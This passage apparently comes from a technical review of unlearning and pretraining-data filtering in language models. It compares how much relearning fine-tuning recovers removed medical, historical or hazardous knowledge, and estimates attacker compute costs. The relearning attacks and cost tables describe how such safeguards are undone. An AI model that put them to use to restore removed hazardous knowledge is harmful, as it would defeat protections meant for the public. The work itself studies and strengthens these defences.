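Attacking the largest model took 20 times as much effort with suppression as with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. RMU added little resistance beyond the filter's, even though the largest RMU model started out worse at medical questions than the suppressed one. So a low score before the attack doesn't explain the suppressed model's resistance.

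Filtering looks very weak here. The attacker needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, compared with 85 million in the Wikipedia experiment. The main reason is probably the unfiltered model that the attacker has to match. It had learned medicine from web pages, not from PubMed, so an attacker who trains on PubMed can catch up partly by learning how PubMed articles are written. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on articles like those in the test.

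A model that matches the unfiltered one on PubMed text may lack its medical knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical exam questions than the filtered one.

The suppressed model takes longer to relearn medicine than a model trained on hardly any medical data takes to learn it, so missing knowledge may not be the only reason for the delay. Gradient ascent may also have left the suppressed model in a state from which medicine is harder to learn. If so, an attacker might be able to change that state with little compute, as Rosati and colleagues did by rescaling. It isn't known whether rescaling would work against this method.

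Suppression modestly increased loss on other subjects. On biology questions, the largest model's loss was 0.59 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. On general questions, it was 0.16 above, compared with 0.03. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made it harder to undo. In the 521-million-parameter model, however, the later start also did more damage to biology and general knowledge, and starting at the beginning kept about 85% of the resistance.

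### Unlearning that withstood longer attacks

These pretraining methods are no help to a developer who already has a finished model. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, report an unlearning method that resisted relearning much better than its rivals. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the unwanted facts, and to answer other questions as it did before. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

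JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with M = (P + Q)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more common measure. The two differ most at the start of unlearning, when the model gives the word "No" a low probability q. The gradient then has size 2(1 − q) for the KL loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for the JSD loss. For q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and 0.046. The smaller gradient avoids an abrupt first change, so the developer can continue unlearning for longer without ruining the model.

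The team tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B with 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They counted a question as correct if the model answered at least one of its many rewordings correctly. By this measure, accuracy fell from 76% to 0%. Accuracy on related questions fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and a judge rated the model's general answers nearly as good as before.

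Singh and colleagues then tried to bring the facts back:

| Fine-tuning data | Length of unlearning | Unlearned facts answered afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 200 steps | 3% |
| Unrelated text | 400 steps | 3% |
| Related questions the model was meant to keep | 200 steps | 23% |
| Related questions the model was meant to keep | 400 steps | 3% |

Longer unlearning gave much more protection against the attack that used related questions. A competing method that used the KL loss scored 51% after the same attack, however long the unlearning lasted.

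Attacks like these can overstate a method's strength because the attacker has none of the forgotten material. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, some models withstood training on retained text but recovered most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had forgotten text. Singh and colleagues therefore also trained their model on the unlearned questions about two of the events and tested it on questions about the other three. It answered 5% of these held-out questions after 200 steps and 15%, or about 9 of 60, after 1,000.

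That is far less than Deeb and Roger recovered from other unlearned models with a similar design. But learning about the Cod Wars may do little to revive facts about Salem. In a test within one topic, the team unlearned the Salem questions, trained the model on up to half of them, and recovered at most one of the held-out answers. The developers ran these attacks themselves, on a small set of facts. In another test, before any relearning, the model still answered 6% of questions when it had to forget 10 people and 17% when it had to forget 20.

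*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) introduces UNDO, a method that adds a step after ordinary unlearning. It damages the unlearned model's weights with noise, then repairs them by distillation, which trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that remains in the unlearned model but doesn't show in its outputs is less likely to carry over. UNDO made both RMU and another unlearning method more resistant to relearning hazardous knowledge, in attacks of up to 500 steps. It takes considerably more compute than ordinary unlearning, but adds little for a developer who was going to distil the model anyway.

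### How much the attacker has to pay

A sceptic could say that these methods only raise the price of an attack. That is true of every method here for which anyone has measured a price. In computing time, the price is also low. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A graphics processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need these times:

| Model under attack | Parameters | Tokens on the target subject | Time on one processor |
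|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression during pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | About half a minute |
| Selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 92 million (plus as much other text) | About 12 minutes |
| Filtered model, *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million | About 9 hours |

Many hobbyists could afford these costs, although they cover only one successful run and an attacker would also have to find settings that work. Data is the larger obstacle. Medical articles and Wikipedia are free, but 305 million tokens on a hazardous subject are harder to collect. Filtering and deletion therefore protect best when the missing knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere. An attacker who already has good documents on the subject may not need to recover that knowledge from the model.

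No one has measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore behaviours like reckless advice or cheating on tests after they have been removed. The fine-tuning attacks in this section all target knowledge, and the published tests of GRAFT and inoculation adapters rely on prompts rather than fine-tuning.

Masking, filtering and suppression also make more work for developers, because they have to happen during pretraining and a mistake in choosing the text means training again. They also weaken the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, and a company that wants biology for its trusted users may have to train and store a second model. NIP avoids these drawbacks only by leaving the behaviour in the model.
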